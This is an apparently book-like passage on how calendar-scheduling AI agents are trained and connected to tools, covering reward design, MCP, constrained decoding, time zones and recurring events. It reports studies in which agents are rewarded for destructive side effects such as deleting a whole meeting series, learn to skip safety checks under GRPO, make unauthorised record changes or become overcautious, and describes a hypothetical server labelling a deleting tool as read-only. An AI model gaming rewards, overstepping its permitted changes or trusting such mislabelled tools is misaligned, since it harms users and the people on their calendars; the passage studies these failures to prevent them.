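Training on about half of these services raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 53.8 to 65.9 on a function-calling test and from 26.4% to 33.5% on simulated customer-service tasks. A language model acting as a reviewer found bugs in 74 of 100 sampled services and judged 14% of the tasks impossible to complete. However, errors in the services affected only about 4% of training runs.

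A second language model can also simulate the tools. This avoids building a database, but the same call may get different answers at different times. If a meeting that the agent had just moved on a simulated calendar reappeared at its old time, the agent would learn little from checking its work. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) deals with this by showing the simulator the earlier calls and its answers to them. When *Agent World Model* trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with tools simulated by GPT-5, the model's function-calling score fell slightly, to 52.5, but its customer-service score rose to 31.3%.

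Developers can also use a simulated calendar directly. Hugging Face's *Calendar Environment* loads its starting data from a file and afterwards runs database queries to check whether the agent completed the task. Its scheduling constraints include access permissions, reasoning about time and coordination among several agents, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

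### How a reward can train an agent to ignore side effects

Training in simulation protects real calendars, but how the agent later behaves on real ones depends partly on what the reward measured. *MUA-RL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 when the agent fully completes the task in line with its instructions and 0 otherwise. This lets the agent choose its own steps and makes it harder to earn reward just by producing well-formed calls. Whether side effects change the reward depends on how the checker defines completion.

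Suppose that Dana asks the agent to cancel tomorrow's call with Sam, and the checker gives a reward of 1 if the simulated calendar shows no call with Sam tomorrow, 20 October. In six of eight runs, the agent leaves the call in place. In one run, it correctly deletes only tomorrow's call, and in another it deletes the whole weekly series, which also removes tomorrow's call. Both of these runs get an advantage of +1.73, so training encourages deleting the series as much as making the correct change. If deleting the series is easier or works more often, the model will learn to do that more often than deleting the single call.

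A checker that also looked at the rest of the calendar would give the series deletion a reward of 0. The group would then have one success, with an advantage of +2.65, and the series deletion would get an advantage of −0.38, like the other failures.

Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, describe the same weakness with a task to update Alice's address. A checklist that covers only Alice will pass an agent that also changes Bob's address. Their reward therefore counts unrequested changes:

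```
reward = correct changes / (required changes + penalty for other changes)
```

If the agent updates Alice's address and also alters Bob's, the reward is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If it updates Alice's address and deletes an unrelated record with ten fields, the reward is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 0.09. On the customer-service tasks, reinforcement learning with this reward and a small reward for correct formatting raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 85.3% to 91.2%.

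StateForge compares only the state at the beginning and end of a run. An agent could move the wrong meeting, realize the mistake, move it back, and still get the full reward unless the simulation recorded the notifications it sent. On a live calendar, Sam might have received two notifications. *Learning What to Change* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) saves the state after every tool call, so its checker also catches temporary changes.

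The agent is a tutor that keeps records about students. Before training, it produced good teaching content in 169 of 180 trials but met all the requirements in only 92. In one trial it wrote an accurate handout and then logged a learning event, which automatically updated the student's profile even though the student had done no work. The new reward combined scores for completing the task, following the right order and teaching well, but any serious unauthorised change set the total to zero. After training, the number of trials with harmful side effects fell from 84 to 18, and the number that met every requirement rose to 145.

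The study didn't test the parts of the reward separately, so the zero rule may not explain all of the improvement. The agent improved mainly where it needed to leave records alone. On tasks where it had to decide which parts of a profile to change, it passed 12 of 30 trials both before and after training. On scheduling tasks, it went from passing all six trials to passing four. The sample is small, but the agent may have become too cautious. *Learning What to Change* attributes part of the difficulty to assigning a single advantage to the whole run. If the agent inspects a record and then edits it wrongly, training discourages the inspection along with the edit.

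### When checking first loses reward

An agent that moves a meeting without checking for conflicts will often succeed, and in fewer steps than an agent that checks. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) built tasks with this structure in *TAP*. The user's request is harmless, but in a small share of cases a hidden fact makes the direct action damaging. The agent can discover the fact by checking, which slightly reduces its reward.

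Training with ordinary GRPO made all three models tested less safe. On one set of tasks, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31.2% of the hazardous cases before training and 86.3% afterwards. Its completion rate in the safe cases rose from 64.8% to 85.9%, so a developer who looked only at safe cases would have seen an improvement.

Dividing by the standard deviation largely cancels the effect of a larger penalty. For example, in a group of eight runs, four might act directly and get a reward of 1.0, three check first and get 0.9, and one cause harm. The harmful run's advantage is about −2.65 whether its reward is −5 or −50, because the standard deviation grows with the penalty. In a group with no harmful runs, where four act directly and four check first, the direct runs get an advantage of +1 and the cautious ones get −1, even though their rewards differ by only 0.1. The model therefore learns only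 to skip the check from that group. When Dong and colleagues multiplied the negative rewards by 4 or 8, most hazardous cases still ended in harm.

Their own method gives much more weight to the worst runs in each group. After training with it, Qwen3-8B caused no harm on the same tasks and completed 94.9% of the safe cases. The improvement was smaller on the other main set of tasks, where the model still caused harm in 66.5% of hazardous cases, down from 91.6% before any training.

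Other choices can push an agent towards acting or towards checking:

- *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) penalises each call that a judge model considers unnecessary. This puts a price on calls, as Toolformer did not, but on a calendar the judge would have to recognise that a second look at Sam's availability can be necessary.
- *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gives a bonus for successful calls that change something and none for read-only calls. The purpose was to make an agent use tools it was neglecting. The same bonus on a calendar could reward needless edits.
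- *StateAlign* (2026) ends a run with zero reward if the agent acts before it has obtained the information it needs, which makes guessing costly.
- A calendar task in Hugging Face's *EnterpriseOps Gym* tells the agent to act "without asking for confirmation". An agent trained only on such tasks would have no opportunity to learn when to ask.

### Teaching the difference between reads and writes

Developers can also use worked examples to teach models caution, as Toolformer used them to teach models to call tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a simulated office with contacts, a calendar, email and tasks, and labelled every tool by its effect. A tool that returns the current date, like Toolformer's calendar, is "pure". Creating or moving an event is an ordinary write, while deleting an event or sending an email is destructive. The agent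 should look up information before it writes and get the user's approval before a destructive call.

Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made 94 destructive calls without approval in 498 tasks, and it changed unrelated items in 10% of tasks. After training on correct trajectories, it completed more than 99% of the tasks with no such violations. Adding examples of mistakes to avoid did not improve the results further.

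The model's habit of asking before irreversible actions transferred only partly to new tools. In a simulated shop that it hadn't seen in training, its overall success rose from 74% to 83%, but it lost much of the habit, apparently because it had linked asking to the names of particular tools. Writing each tool's effect into its description helped only a little.

The labels also simplify what happens on a shared calendar. Kovalenko and Redchych list moving an event as a write that the agent can correct later, so their rule requires the agent to look at the event but not to get approval. That is reasonable for an entry that only Dana can see. If the event is a call with Sam, the agent can restore the old time, but Sam may already have accepted another commitment then.

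## How a model's text becomes a calendar request

Training makes a model more likely to produce a suitable tool call, but the call is still text. To move Dana's meeting, a program has to find the call in the model's output, check it, attach Dana's credentials and send it to the calendar service. Most of the checks cover the call's format, so a correctly formatted call with the wrong day can pass.

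### The schema and the call

A schema is a machine-readable description of a tool's name, its arguments and their types. The program puts the schemas into the context, usually in JSON, a text format that stores data as pairs of names and values. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes an `update_event` tool with 23 arguments. (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents.) A shortened schema with three of those arguments might look like this:

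```
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "description": "Updates an event on the given calendar.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "eventId":   {"type": "string"},
      "startTime": {"type": "string",
                    "description": "New start, local time, no UTC offset"},
      "notificationLevel": {"type": "string",
                    "enum": ["NONE", "EXTERNAL_ONLY", "ALL"]}
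    },
    "required": ["eventId"]
  }
}
```

Google requires only the identifier. It also uses the descriptions to instruct the model, for example to set a separate `timeZone` argument only if the user has named a time zone. If the agent takes Dana's request literally, the model might write this call:

```
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "arguments": {
    "eventId": "call-1020",
    "startTime": "2026-10-27T09:00:00"
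  }
}
```

Defaults replace the arguments that the call leaves out. Google's server keeps the meeting's length if the call gives no end time and uses Dana's time zone if the call names none, so the meeting is set for 9:00 in New York and 13:00 in London. The notification level defaults to "ALL", so Sam also gets an email. The defaults therefore decide whose "same time" to keep and how to tell Sam, which Dana didn't specify.

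### From the program to the server and back

The program compares the call with the schema and rejects it if, say, `eventId` is missing. It then wraps the call in a request and adds an access token, a string showing that Dana has allowed this program to use the calendar. Under the current version of MCP, the request looks roughly like this:

```
POST /mcp/v1
Authorization: Bearer (Dana's access token)
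MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: update_event

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "update_event",
            "arguments": {"eventId": "call-1020",
                          "startTime": "2026-10-27T09:00:00"},
            "_meta": (protocol version and client details)}}
```

The model never needs to see the token, so it can't copy the token into an email by mistake. But the permission that Google requires for `update_event` applies to calendar events in general, so the same token would also let the program move Dana's other meetings.

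If the update succeeds, the tool returns the updated event as the observation. If it fails, the response takes one of two forms. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, reserves protocol errors for faulty requests, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Problems such as a date in the past come back as ordinary results marked `isError`, with a written explanation. Programs should pass these explanations to the model so it can correct the call.

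An agent without such an explanation may just try again. *Resilient Write* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose file-writing tool silently rejected a document because part of it resembled a secret key. The agent sent the same document five times over about two minutes before it tried another method.

### Constrained decoding

A model can break a schema by leaving out a bracket, or by writing "yes" where the tool accepts only three fixed values. Constrained decoding prevents this while the model is still writing. The program turns the schema into rules that determine, for any unfinished text, which tokens could still lead to a valid call. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. If V is the set of valid next tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the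 new probability is:

```
p'(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) for all u in V)    if t is in V
p'(t) = 0                                      otherwise
```

Suppose that the model has just begun the value of `notificationLevel`. With illustrative probabilities, and treating each value as one token, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| ALL | 0.48 | 0.60 |
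| NONE | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| EXTERNAL_ONLY | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Sam | 0.15 | 0 |
| yes | 0.05 | 0 |

The call always fits the schema unless the output reaches its length limit first, but its contents can still be wrong. "ALL" is still twice as likely as "NONE" after masking, because the probabilities of the valid tokens are all divided by the same sum, which leaves their ratios unchanged. The same applies to 27 and 28 October, which are both valid dates, and to the event identifiers for calls with two different Sams. A developer could rule out invented events by restricting `eventId` to identifiers that an earlier search returned, but if the search found the calls with both Sams, the model could still choose the wrong one.

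Masking can also hide an error. Suppose that Dana wants an event on the sales team's calendar, which the agent can't reach, and that the schema permits only `team-design` and `personal`. The model starts with `team` with a probability of 0.6 and `personal` with 0.4. After `team`, it gives `-sales` 0.9 and `-design` 0.1. Without masking, the most likely result is `team-sales`, which the server rejects with an error that the agent can act on. With masking, `team` is still a valid start, but only `-design` can follow it. The event ends up on the design team's calendar in 60% of runs, compared with 6% (0.6 × 0.1) without masking.

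This is a silent failure, a wrong action that returns no error. Developers can make it less likely by giving the model a valid alternative to completing the call, such as asking Dana a question.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 so that developers wouldn't have to write a separate connection for every pairing of an agent and a service. The agent's program contains a client, which sends requests to a server. The server offers the tools and usually calls an existing service, such as Google Calendar, to do the work. In July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, although one developer can account for many of these.

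Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) specifies that messages use an existing standard, JSON-RPC 2.0. Each request has an identifying number, a method and usually some parameters. The response repeats the number, so the client can match it to the request, and contains either a result or an error. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request to get each tool's name, description and schema. The server may leave out tools that the user's permissions don't cover, so the list for an agent with read-only permission might not include `update_event`. The client can store the list for a period set by the server and subscribe to notices of changes.

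The July version removed the opening exchange and the sessions that earlier versions used. Each request now has to contain everything the server needs to process it. The server can't infer from the last search which event the agent means, so the model has to copy the event's identifier into the next call. For these identifiers, the Model Context Protocol specification favours strings with no readable structure, which a model can't easily guess. Dana can't tell from `eventId` alone which Sam a proposed change affects, so the program needs to look up the event and show its details.

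A server can also respond to a call with `input_required` and a question for the user. The client collects the answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached. A calendar server could use this to make Dana choose between one occurrence and the whole series before it changes anything. Supabase, a database company quoted in the Model Context Protocol announcement, wants to use the feature to ask users to confirm queries that would delete data.

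### Hints about what a tool does

A server can attach hints to each tool to help the client decide when to ask for approval. A March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) describes four hints and their defaults. The last column shows Google's values for its `update_event` tool.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | `update_event` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | False |
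| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may go beyond adding things | True | False |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | True |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people or systems | True | False |

By default, an unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive, so a cautious client would ask before using one even if it only lists events. According to the same Model Context Protocol post, many servers omit the hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

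The server's developer sets each hint, and the protocol doesn't check it against what the server's code does. A scheduling add-on could offer a tool called `check_availability`, label it read-only and delete events whenever an agent calls it. A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would run it without asking Dana. The current specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

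This leaves open how a client should decide which servers to trust. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't rely on. As a compromise, the project called the values hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them. As the Model Context Protocol post acknowledges, most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust, so someone who installs a dubious server also accepts its hints. A read-only access token gives much stronger protection, because the calendar service itself rejects any write made with that token.

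Hints from an honest server can also be misleading. Google's `update_event` has its `destructiveHint` set to false, which by Google's definition means the tool can only add things, but it can remove attendees and attachments, and it replaces the old start time with the new one. Its `openWorldHint` is also false, which is hard to reconcile with a default that emails every attendee, including people outside the user's organisation. The `idempotentHint` is more accurate for the stored event, since setting the start to 9:00 twice leaves it at 9:00, but the client can't use it to determine whether Sam would get a second email.

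### Choosing among many tools

One agent may have tools for calendars, email, files and chat, often from several servers. Each tool's schema takes up space in the model's context. If a schema averages 400 tokens, nine calendar tools take up 3,600 tokens and 300 tools take up 120,000. Tool names can also clash, for example when two servers each offer a tool called `search`. The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to distinguish such tools, for example by adding a prefix for each server.

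Google's *MCP Reference* advises developers that smaller sets of tools can help an agent perform better. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) cites earlier work for the view that schema-based calling becomes hard to scale with hundreds or thousands of tools. Neither source reports measurements of its own, so neither shows how much accuracy a calendar agent with nine tools would lose if its developer added another fifty.

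Choosing the wrong write tool can also affect other people. If the model moves the call by deleting the event and creating another, the new time may be right, but Sam may receive a cancellation and a new invitation, and Sam's earlier reply is lost.

A small set of tools also limits what the agent can do. In one *Agent-Diff* task, the agent must create a calendar for a stargazing group and give a co-organiser called Yuki write access. None of the nine tools in Anthropic's Google Calendar connection can create or share a calendar, so an agent with only those tools can't complete the task. The same limit prevents it from sharing Dana's calendar with the wrong person.

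### Writing code instead of separate calls

An agent that makes one call at a time may need 13 rounds to move 12 of Dana's meetings by an hour, one for the search and 12 for the updates. Some models can issue several calls in one round. Each round takes time and computing power, but it also lets the program check a single change or ask Dana about it.

The model can instead write a short program that uses the calendar's own interface. *Agent-Diff* tests this by having agents write Bash or Python code for copies of Google Calendar and three other office services. Pysklo and colleagues argue that code scales better than a long list of schemas but requires the agent to plan and keep track of more. Their 60 calendar tasks need at least 5.9 calls on average and cover 37 functions of the calendar interface. All the models they tested wrote code, so the scores can't show whether they would have done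 better with separate tool calls.

A script could make all 12 changes in one round and keep the search results out of the model's context, but it would repeat a mistake just as quickly. If its search for "Sam" also matches "Samantha", the script may move both people's meetings before any result reaches the model.

Direct access also exposes details that a well-designed tool hides. As Google's *Events* explains, a request to change an event overwrites any list it includes. Suppose that Dana wants to add Priya to the call with Sam. This request looks right but removes Sam:

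```
PATCH /calendars/primary/events/call-1020
{"attendees": [{"email": "priya@example.com"}]}
```

Google's `update_event` tool avoids this by having separate arguments for added and removed attendees, so the model only has to name Priya.

A program can still supervise the code that a model writes. The test system in *Agent-Diff* intercepts all the code's network traffic and sends it to the copied services. A product could intercept traffic in a similar way, letting requests for information through and holding changes and deletions for approval.

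### Dividing the work among several agents

*ScheduleMe* (Wijerathne et al., 2025) divides calendar work among five agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. A supervisor talks to the user and sends each task to one of four specialists, one each for checking availability, creating events, editing them and deleting them. The specialists have few tools to choose from and communicate only through the supervisor.

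They tested the system with 120 requests, 20 in each of six languages. These are the numbers of correct results:

| Task | English | French, German, Tamil, Sinhala and Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Create an event | 5 of 5 | 24 of 25 |
| Check availability | 5 of 5 | 22 of 25 |
| Edit an event | 5 of 5 | 15 of 25 |
| Delete an event | 5 of 5 | 16 of 25 |

The English score doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate, because a system that failed 10% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of getting all 20 requests right. In a separate study, 20 users reported a 92% success rate, but they judged their own results.

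Editing and deleting events were harder in the other languages, probably because the agent first has to find the event. The system sometimes translated a title into English and then retrieved or deleted the wrong event. It also confused events with similar titles and sent some requests to the wrong specialist, even though there were only four.

Wijerathne and colleagues didn't compare *ScheduleMe* with a single agent that had the same tools, so their results can't show whether dividing the work helped. Dividing it does add model runs. To move Dana's call, a single agent might run the model three times, for the search, the update and the reply. In *ScheduleMe*, the supervisor would run three times, before, between and after two specialists. Each specialist would run twice, once to call its tool and once to report back, for seven runs in all across the three agents. The specialists also keep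 no memory of the conversation, so if the supervisor's instruction leaves out that Dana meant only tomorrow's call, the editing agent won't have that information.

The instructions can also be inconsistent. The prompt for creating events requires a check for conflicts first, but the prompt for editing them doesn't, so the agent may move a meeting without checking. In the supervisor's prompt as printed in the paper, the editing agent has two different names, and the list of permitted destinations omits the deletion agent. The supervisor evidently reached it anyway, since all five English deletions succeeded. Wijerathne and colleagues plan to add constrained decoding. They would need to correct the list first, because if the printed one were strictly enforced, the supervisor couldn't reach the deletion agent.

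## Working out the exact time, person and occurrence

Before an agent can call `update_event`, it has to turn "my Tuesday call with Sam" into one event identifier and "next week, same time" into one start time. This takes several small steps, and a mistake in any of them produces a wrong value that looks as exact as the right one.

### Relative dates and missing details

With Monday 19 October in its context, the agent can work out that next week's Tuesday is the 27th. "Next Tuesday" would have been harder, because some people would mean the 20th and others the 27th. Calendars also differ on whether a week starts on Sunday or Monday, so a request made on a Sunday to move something to "next week" could mean either of two weeks. And if the program inserts the date only when a conversation begins, the agent will get "tomorrow" wrong by a day when Dana continues the conversation the next morning.

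Many requests leave out the length of the meeting, the time zone or even the hour. Developers can write rules for these gaps. *Simplicity is Enough*, the paper on improving prompts automatically, includes a meeting-scheduler prompt that an optimiser wrote using GPT-5. Under this prompt, the assistant must return an error and propose defaults if the start time is missing. If the time zone is missing, it must assume local time and note the assumption. The time zone rule works for a meeting in one city, but on a call between New York and London, "local time" could mean either person's.

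### "Same time" across the clock change

A time zone such as `America/New_York` is a set of rules that gives a region's offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on any date. New York is at UTC−4 in summer and UTC−5 in winter, while London is at UTC+1 in summer and UTC+0 in winter. In 2026, American clocks go back on 1 November, according to USAFacts' *Why does daylight saving time exist?* UK clocks go back on 25 October, according to a British government page still titled *The clocks go back 27 October*, the date in 2024. An agent that searched the web and read only that title would get the wrong date for 2026.

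For one week, then, London is four hours ahead of New York instead of five:

| Tuesday | New York | UTC | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October, the original call | 9:00 | 13:00 | 14:00 |
| 27 October, keeping Dana's hour | 9:00 | 13:00 | 13:00 |
| 27 October, keeping Sam's hour | 10:00 | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| 3 November, both hours restored | 9:00 | 14:00 | 14:00 |

On 27 October, "same time" could mean the same time in New York or the same time in London, and the agent's choice depends on how it calculates the new time. If it adds seven days to the New York time, the call stays at 9:00 for Dana but moves to 13:00 for Sam. Adding seven days to the London time keeps the call at 14:00 for Sam and moves it to 10:00 for Dana. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so Dana can't see from the result that there was a choice.

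Adding 168 hours in UTC happens to give Dana's reading, but the same method fails a week later. Adding 336 hours to the original call gives 13:00 UTC on 3 November, which is 8:00 in New York and 13:00 in London, so the local time of the call changes for both people.

Some evidence supports Dana's reading. The series uses New York time, so the calendar has already placed next Tuesday's regular call at 13:00 in London. But Sam may not have noticed, and may have lunch then. The clock change also affects which times are reasonable to suggest. If both people work from 9:00 to 17:00, their hours normally overlap from 9:00 to 12:00 New York time. In the last week of October they overlap until 13:00.

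Recurring meetings with more people have the same problem. *Deep Personalization* (2026) includes a test scenario with a daily meeting over two weeks for staff in Singapore, London and Los Angeles. American clocks go forward halfway through, so the meeting's UTC time has to change if it is to stay at the same hour in Los Angeles.

### How often models get clock times wrong

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven models on clock changes, time zones, the date line and business days. GPT-5 Pro wrote 500 realistic questions, and three people checked them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly. GPT-5-nano got 73.2% right and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 57.8%, while the four open models that ran properly scored between 10.2% and 28.0%. These are small models, and the limit of 128 tokens per reply left them little room to reason, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

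The benchmark also separates errors of format from errors of calculation. Phi-4, an open Microsoft model, gave well-formed answers to 74.6% of a larger set of computer-generated questions. Spelling out the required format raised that share to 97.8%, but the share of correct answers fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. After training on 60,011 generated examples, four open models scored between 74.6% and 86.6% on questions of the same kind. The three with usable results on the realistic questions scored only 36.6% to 45.2% on those, which suggests that they had learned the templates better than the rules.

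*Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) examined 200 wrong answers that Llama3-70B, an older model, gave when converting times between places. The model used the wrong UTC offset for at least one place in 48.2% of them and mishandled daylight saving in 25.3%. In another 22.3%, it had both offsets right but calculated the time difference incorrectly. Nearly three quarters of the errors therefore concerned facts about local clocks, which a program can look up.

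A larger model may have learned more of these facts, but governments keep changing them. IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026b* (2026), an update to the reference data that most software uses, records that British Columbia has moved permanently to UTC−7. Lane (2026), in *Update time zone data files to tzdata release 2026c*, adds permanent changes in Alberta and Morocco. A model trained on the old rules would put Vancouver back on UTC−8 in November, and a December call scheduled using those rules would be an hour off. The United States may also change its rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill for permanent daylight saving time in July, but Skinner (2026), in *Daylight Saving Time Ends Today*, reports that it has stalled in the Senate.

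A calendar event's description can also give a different time from its stored start. In one task from *AutomationBench* (2026), an event's description mentions "2:00 PM PST" but its stored start is 19:00 UTC, and the agent has to resolve a conflict at 14:00 UTC. An agent that trusts the description and ignores the time zone reads 2:00 PM as 14:00 UTC and finds a conflict that doesn't exist. The stored start should normally take precedence over the description because the calendar service uses it.

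### Knowing how much time has passed

An agent may find that Sam is free at 9:00, wait while Dana has lunch, and then book the slot. To judge whether to check Sam's calendar again, it needs to know how long ago it last checked. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) notes that a model can receive timestamps through its prompt but has no access to the time that passes while it generates text. It also can't sense how long a tool or a user takes to respond.

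Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether timestamps are enough. They built 1,864 conversations in which a tool returns some information and the user later asks a question that depends on it. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. People judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from what it had, and 3,016 cases in which they clearly agreed went into the test. The score averages two rates:

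```
score = ½ × (share of "call again" cases where the model called
             + share of "just answer" cases where it didn't)
```

Guessing would score 50%. The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none passed 65% with them. When given timestamps, most models called tools more often whether the information was stale or fresh, so they didn't become much better at telling the two apart. They also called tools more as conversations grew longer, perhaps because they treated the number of turns as a sign of elapsed time.

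Longer reasoning barely helped. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces contained a timestamp. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect, although detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Training on similar cases brought much larger gains in small open models. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found a related weakness in simulated job negotiations, where giving agents the remaining time at each turn changed the outcomes, even though they already had the total time.

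Cheng and colleagues' models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge time better. A calendar program can avoid relying on the model's judgment by recording when each free/busy result arrived and requiring a new search once the result is, say, ten minutes old.

### Which Sam

Resolving a name, unlike resolving a date, depends on whom Dana knows. Tuesday's calendar is a better place to start than the company directory, because Dana described Sam by the call. The directory might list three people called Sam, while the calendar might show only one. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified only when the request and the available context together don't determine what the user wants. By that definition, the name "Sam" no longer makes the request underspecified once the agent finds a single Tuesday call with a Sam.

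Even after moving the right event, the agent may message the wrong person if it searches the contacts for "Sam". It should take the address from the event's guest list instead. A program can enforce this by letting the email tool accept only addresses from the event the agent just changed.

Other requests describe people by their position. A test request in *ASPERA* (2025), which simulates an office assistant's work, asks for "bi-weekly" sessions with "the reports of my reports". The agent has to look up the user's team, then look up the team of each person in it, and invite everyone found in the second step. If it stops after the first lookup, it invites the user's direct reports instead. The agent also has to interpret "bi-weekly", which can mean twice a week or every two weeks.

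### One occurrence or the whole series

Dana's call exists in the calendar mainly as a rule. The format comes from iCalendar, a standard for exchanging calendar data that Desruisseaux (2009) edited as *Internet Calendaring and Scheduling Core Object Specification (iCalendar)*. If the series began on Tuesday 6 January, its record might contain:

```
id:          k3v9
start:       2026-01-06T09:00:00, America/New_York
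recurrence:  RRULE:FREQ=WEEKLY
```

The last line means "repeat every week", and the start supplies the day and the hour. According to Google's *Recurring events*, the exception that results from changing a single occurrence points back to the series and keeps the time that the rule originally gave. If the agent moves tomorrow's call by a week, the exception looks like this:

```
id:                k3v9_20261020T130000Z
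recurringEventId:  k3v9
originalStartTime: 2026-10-20T09:00:00-04:00
start:             2026-10-27T09:00:00-04:00
```

The rule itself stays as it was, which is why the moved call clashes with the regular one on 27 October.

The two identifiers are easy to confuse. In an example that Google (2011) gave developers, an occurrence's identifier is the series identifier followed by the original start in UTC. A model that drops the ending will edit the whole series. If that edit sets the series to start on 27 October, tomorrow's call would disappear and next Tuesday would have one call, as Dana may have wanted. But the rule would no longer generate the calls from January to October, so Dana would lose the record of them.

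The search tool can make this mistake more likely. By default, Google's service lists a repeating event as one record and leaves out its ordinary occurrences. A tool built on that default would give the model the series record `k3v9`, which starts in January, but no record for tomorrow's occurrence. Developers can avoid this by setting the `singleEvents` option, which returns each occurrence separately and omits the series record.

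A third possibility is to change one occurrence and all those after it. Google's service needs two requests for this. The first ends the old series by adding an `UNTIL` date to its rule, and the second creates a new series with the change. An agent that makes only the first request cancels all the later occurrences.

Ordinary software also gets series edits wrong. In the bug report *Adjusting the time of a recurring google calendar event deletes all recurrences*, a user of GNOME's desktop calendar moved a weekly event one hour earlier and applied the change to every copy. The program deleted all the earlier occurrences and left a duplicate in the current week. A developer's forum post, *Google Calendar API sometimes silently fails to update recurrence rules*, describes an update that returned success but left the rule unchanged. Two individual reports are little evidence of how common these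 faults are. An agent can guard against both by rereading the series after the edit.

Models can also misunderstand what moving a meeting requires. In *ASPERA*, a user asked an agent to reschedule the afternoon's conflicting meetings to the same time the next day. The agent added copies to the next day and left the originals in place. When a user asked for a day to be reorganised so that the important meetings came first, an agent changed the meetings' importance labels instead of their times.

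### Finding a common free slot

Once the agent knows the people and the dates, it may still have to find a time. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) tests this skill separately from tool use by putting everyone's schedule in the prompt. In one example, Gerald and Melissa need to meet for half an hour on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00, as early as possible. Gerald is busy from 10:30 to 11:00, 12:00 to 14:00 and 14:30 to 15:00. Melissa is busy from 9:00 to 9:30, 10:00 to 11:00 and 12:30 to 16:00, so the earliest they can meet is 9:30.

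The 1,000 calendar problems involved either two to seven people on one day or two people over one to five days. In 2024, the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solved 48.9% of them, and GPT-4 solved 41.2%. When Zheng and colleagues asked models to check and correct their own answers on the benchmark's trip-planning problems, accuracy fell.

Those scores are now out of date. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, ran newer models on the same kind of problem. They also tried a second arrangement, in which the model translates the request into a formal planning language and an external planner computes the answer. These are the shares of calendar problems solved, in per cent:

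| Model | Model alone | With external planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88 | 93.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9 | 85.3 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 93.0 | 93.0 |

La Malfa and colleagues used three runs of 50 problems and had GPT-5-mini judge the answers, whereas Zheng and colleagues required an exact match. The rise since 2024 is too large for that difference alone to explain, but gaps of two or three points between the newer models mean little.

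A planner finds a correct solution to the problem it receives, so its remaining failures must come from somewhere else. The model may have translated the request wrongly, or the judge may have misread the result. For ordinary meetings the formal planning language is also more than the task needs. A short program can find the earliest slot:

```
t = start of working hours
for each busy period of any attendee, in order of start:
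    if period.start − t ≥ meeting length:
        return t
    t = the later of t and period.end
if end of working hours − t ≥ meeting length:
    return t
return "no common slot"
```

For Gerald and Melissa, `t` begins at 9:00, moves to 9:30 after Melissa's first meeting, and stays there because the next busy period starts at 10:00. If the schedules are correct, the program gives the same correct answer every time, however many people attend.

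### Letting code do the calculation

*Engineering an Agentic Scheduler* (Sze and Zhang, November 2026) describes an application for Microsoft's Azure cloud that divides the work this way. In its example, three teams share a martial arts gym. One team needs two sparring sessions of two hours each, at least two days apart, and other teams have already booked parts of the week.

The application first converts old schedules and the user's requirements into explicit constraints, which a person can review. The agent then chooses candidate dates, uses tools to find open slots and proposes times for the sessions. Ordinary code checks the session length, total hours, spacing and any conflicts. The application, not the model, holds the current schedule. If the agent proposes Monday and Tuesday for the two sparring sessions, the spacing check rejects the proposal regardless of the agent's reasons.

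Sze and Zhang still use a model because some preferences are hard to write as rules, such as keeping Friday "relatively light" or following the pattern of earlier schedules. The model interprets these preferences and decides what to try next. Dividing the work between model and code this way seems right for calendars too. In the experiments above, models made mistakes with offsets and dates, which code handles well, but no fixed program can work out what Dana means by "my Tuesday call".

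Applied to Dana's request, the model could return the event, the scope of the change and the words "same time", without calculating a date. The program would then compute both readings:

```
a = 27 October, 9:00 in America/New_York
b = 27 October, 14:00 in Europe/London
if a and b are different moments:
    ask whose hour to keep
```

The program asks Dana the question only when the answer affects someone. When the two cities' clocks are five hours apart, `a` and `b` are the same moment, so it doesn't ask her.

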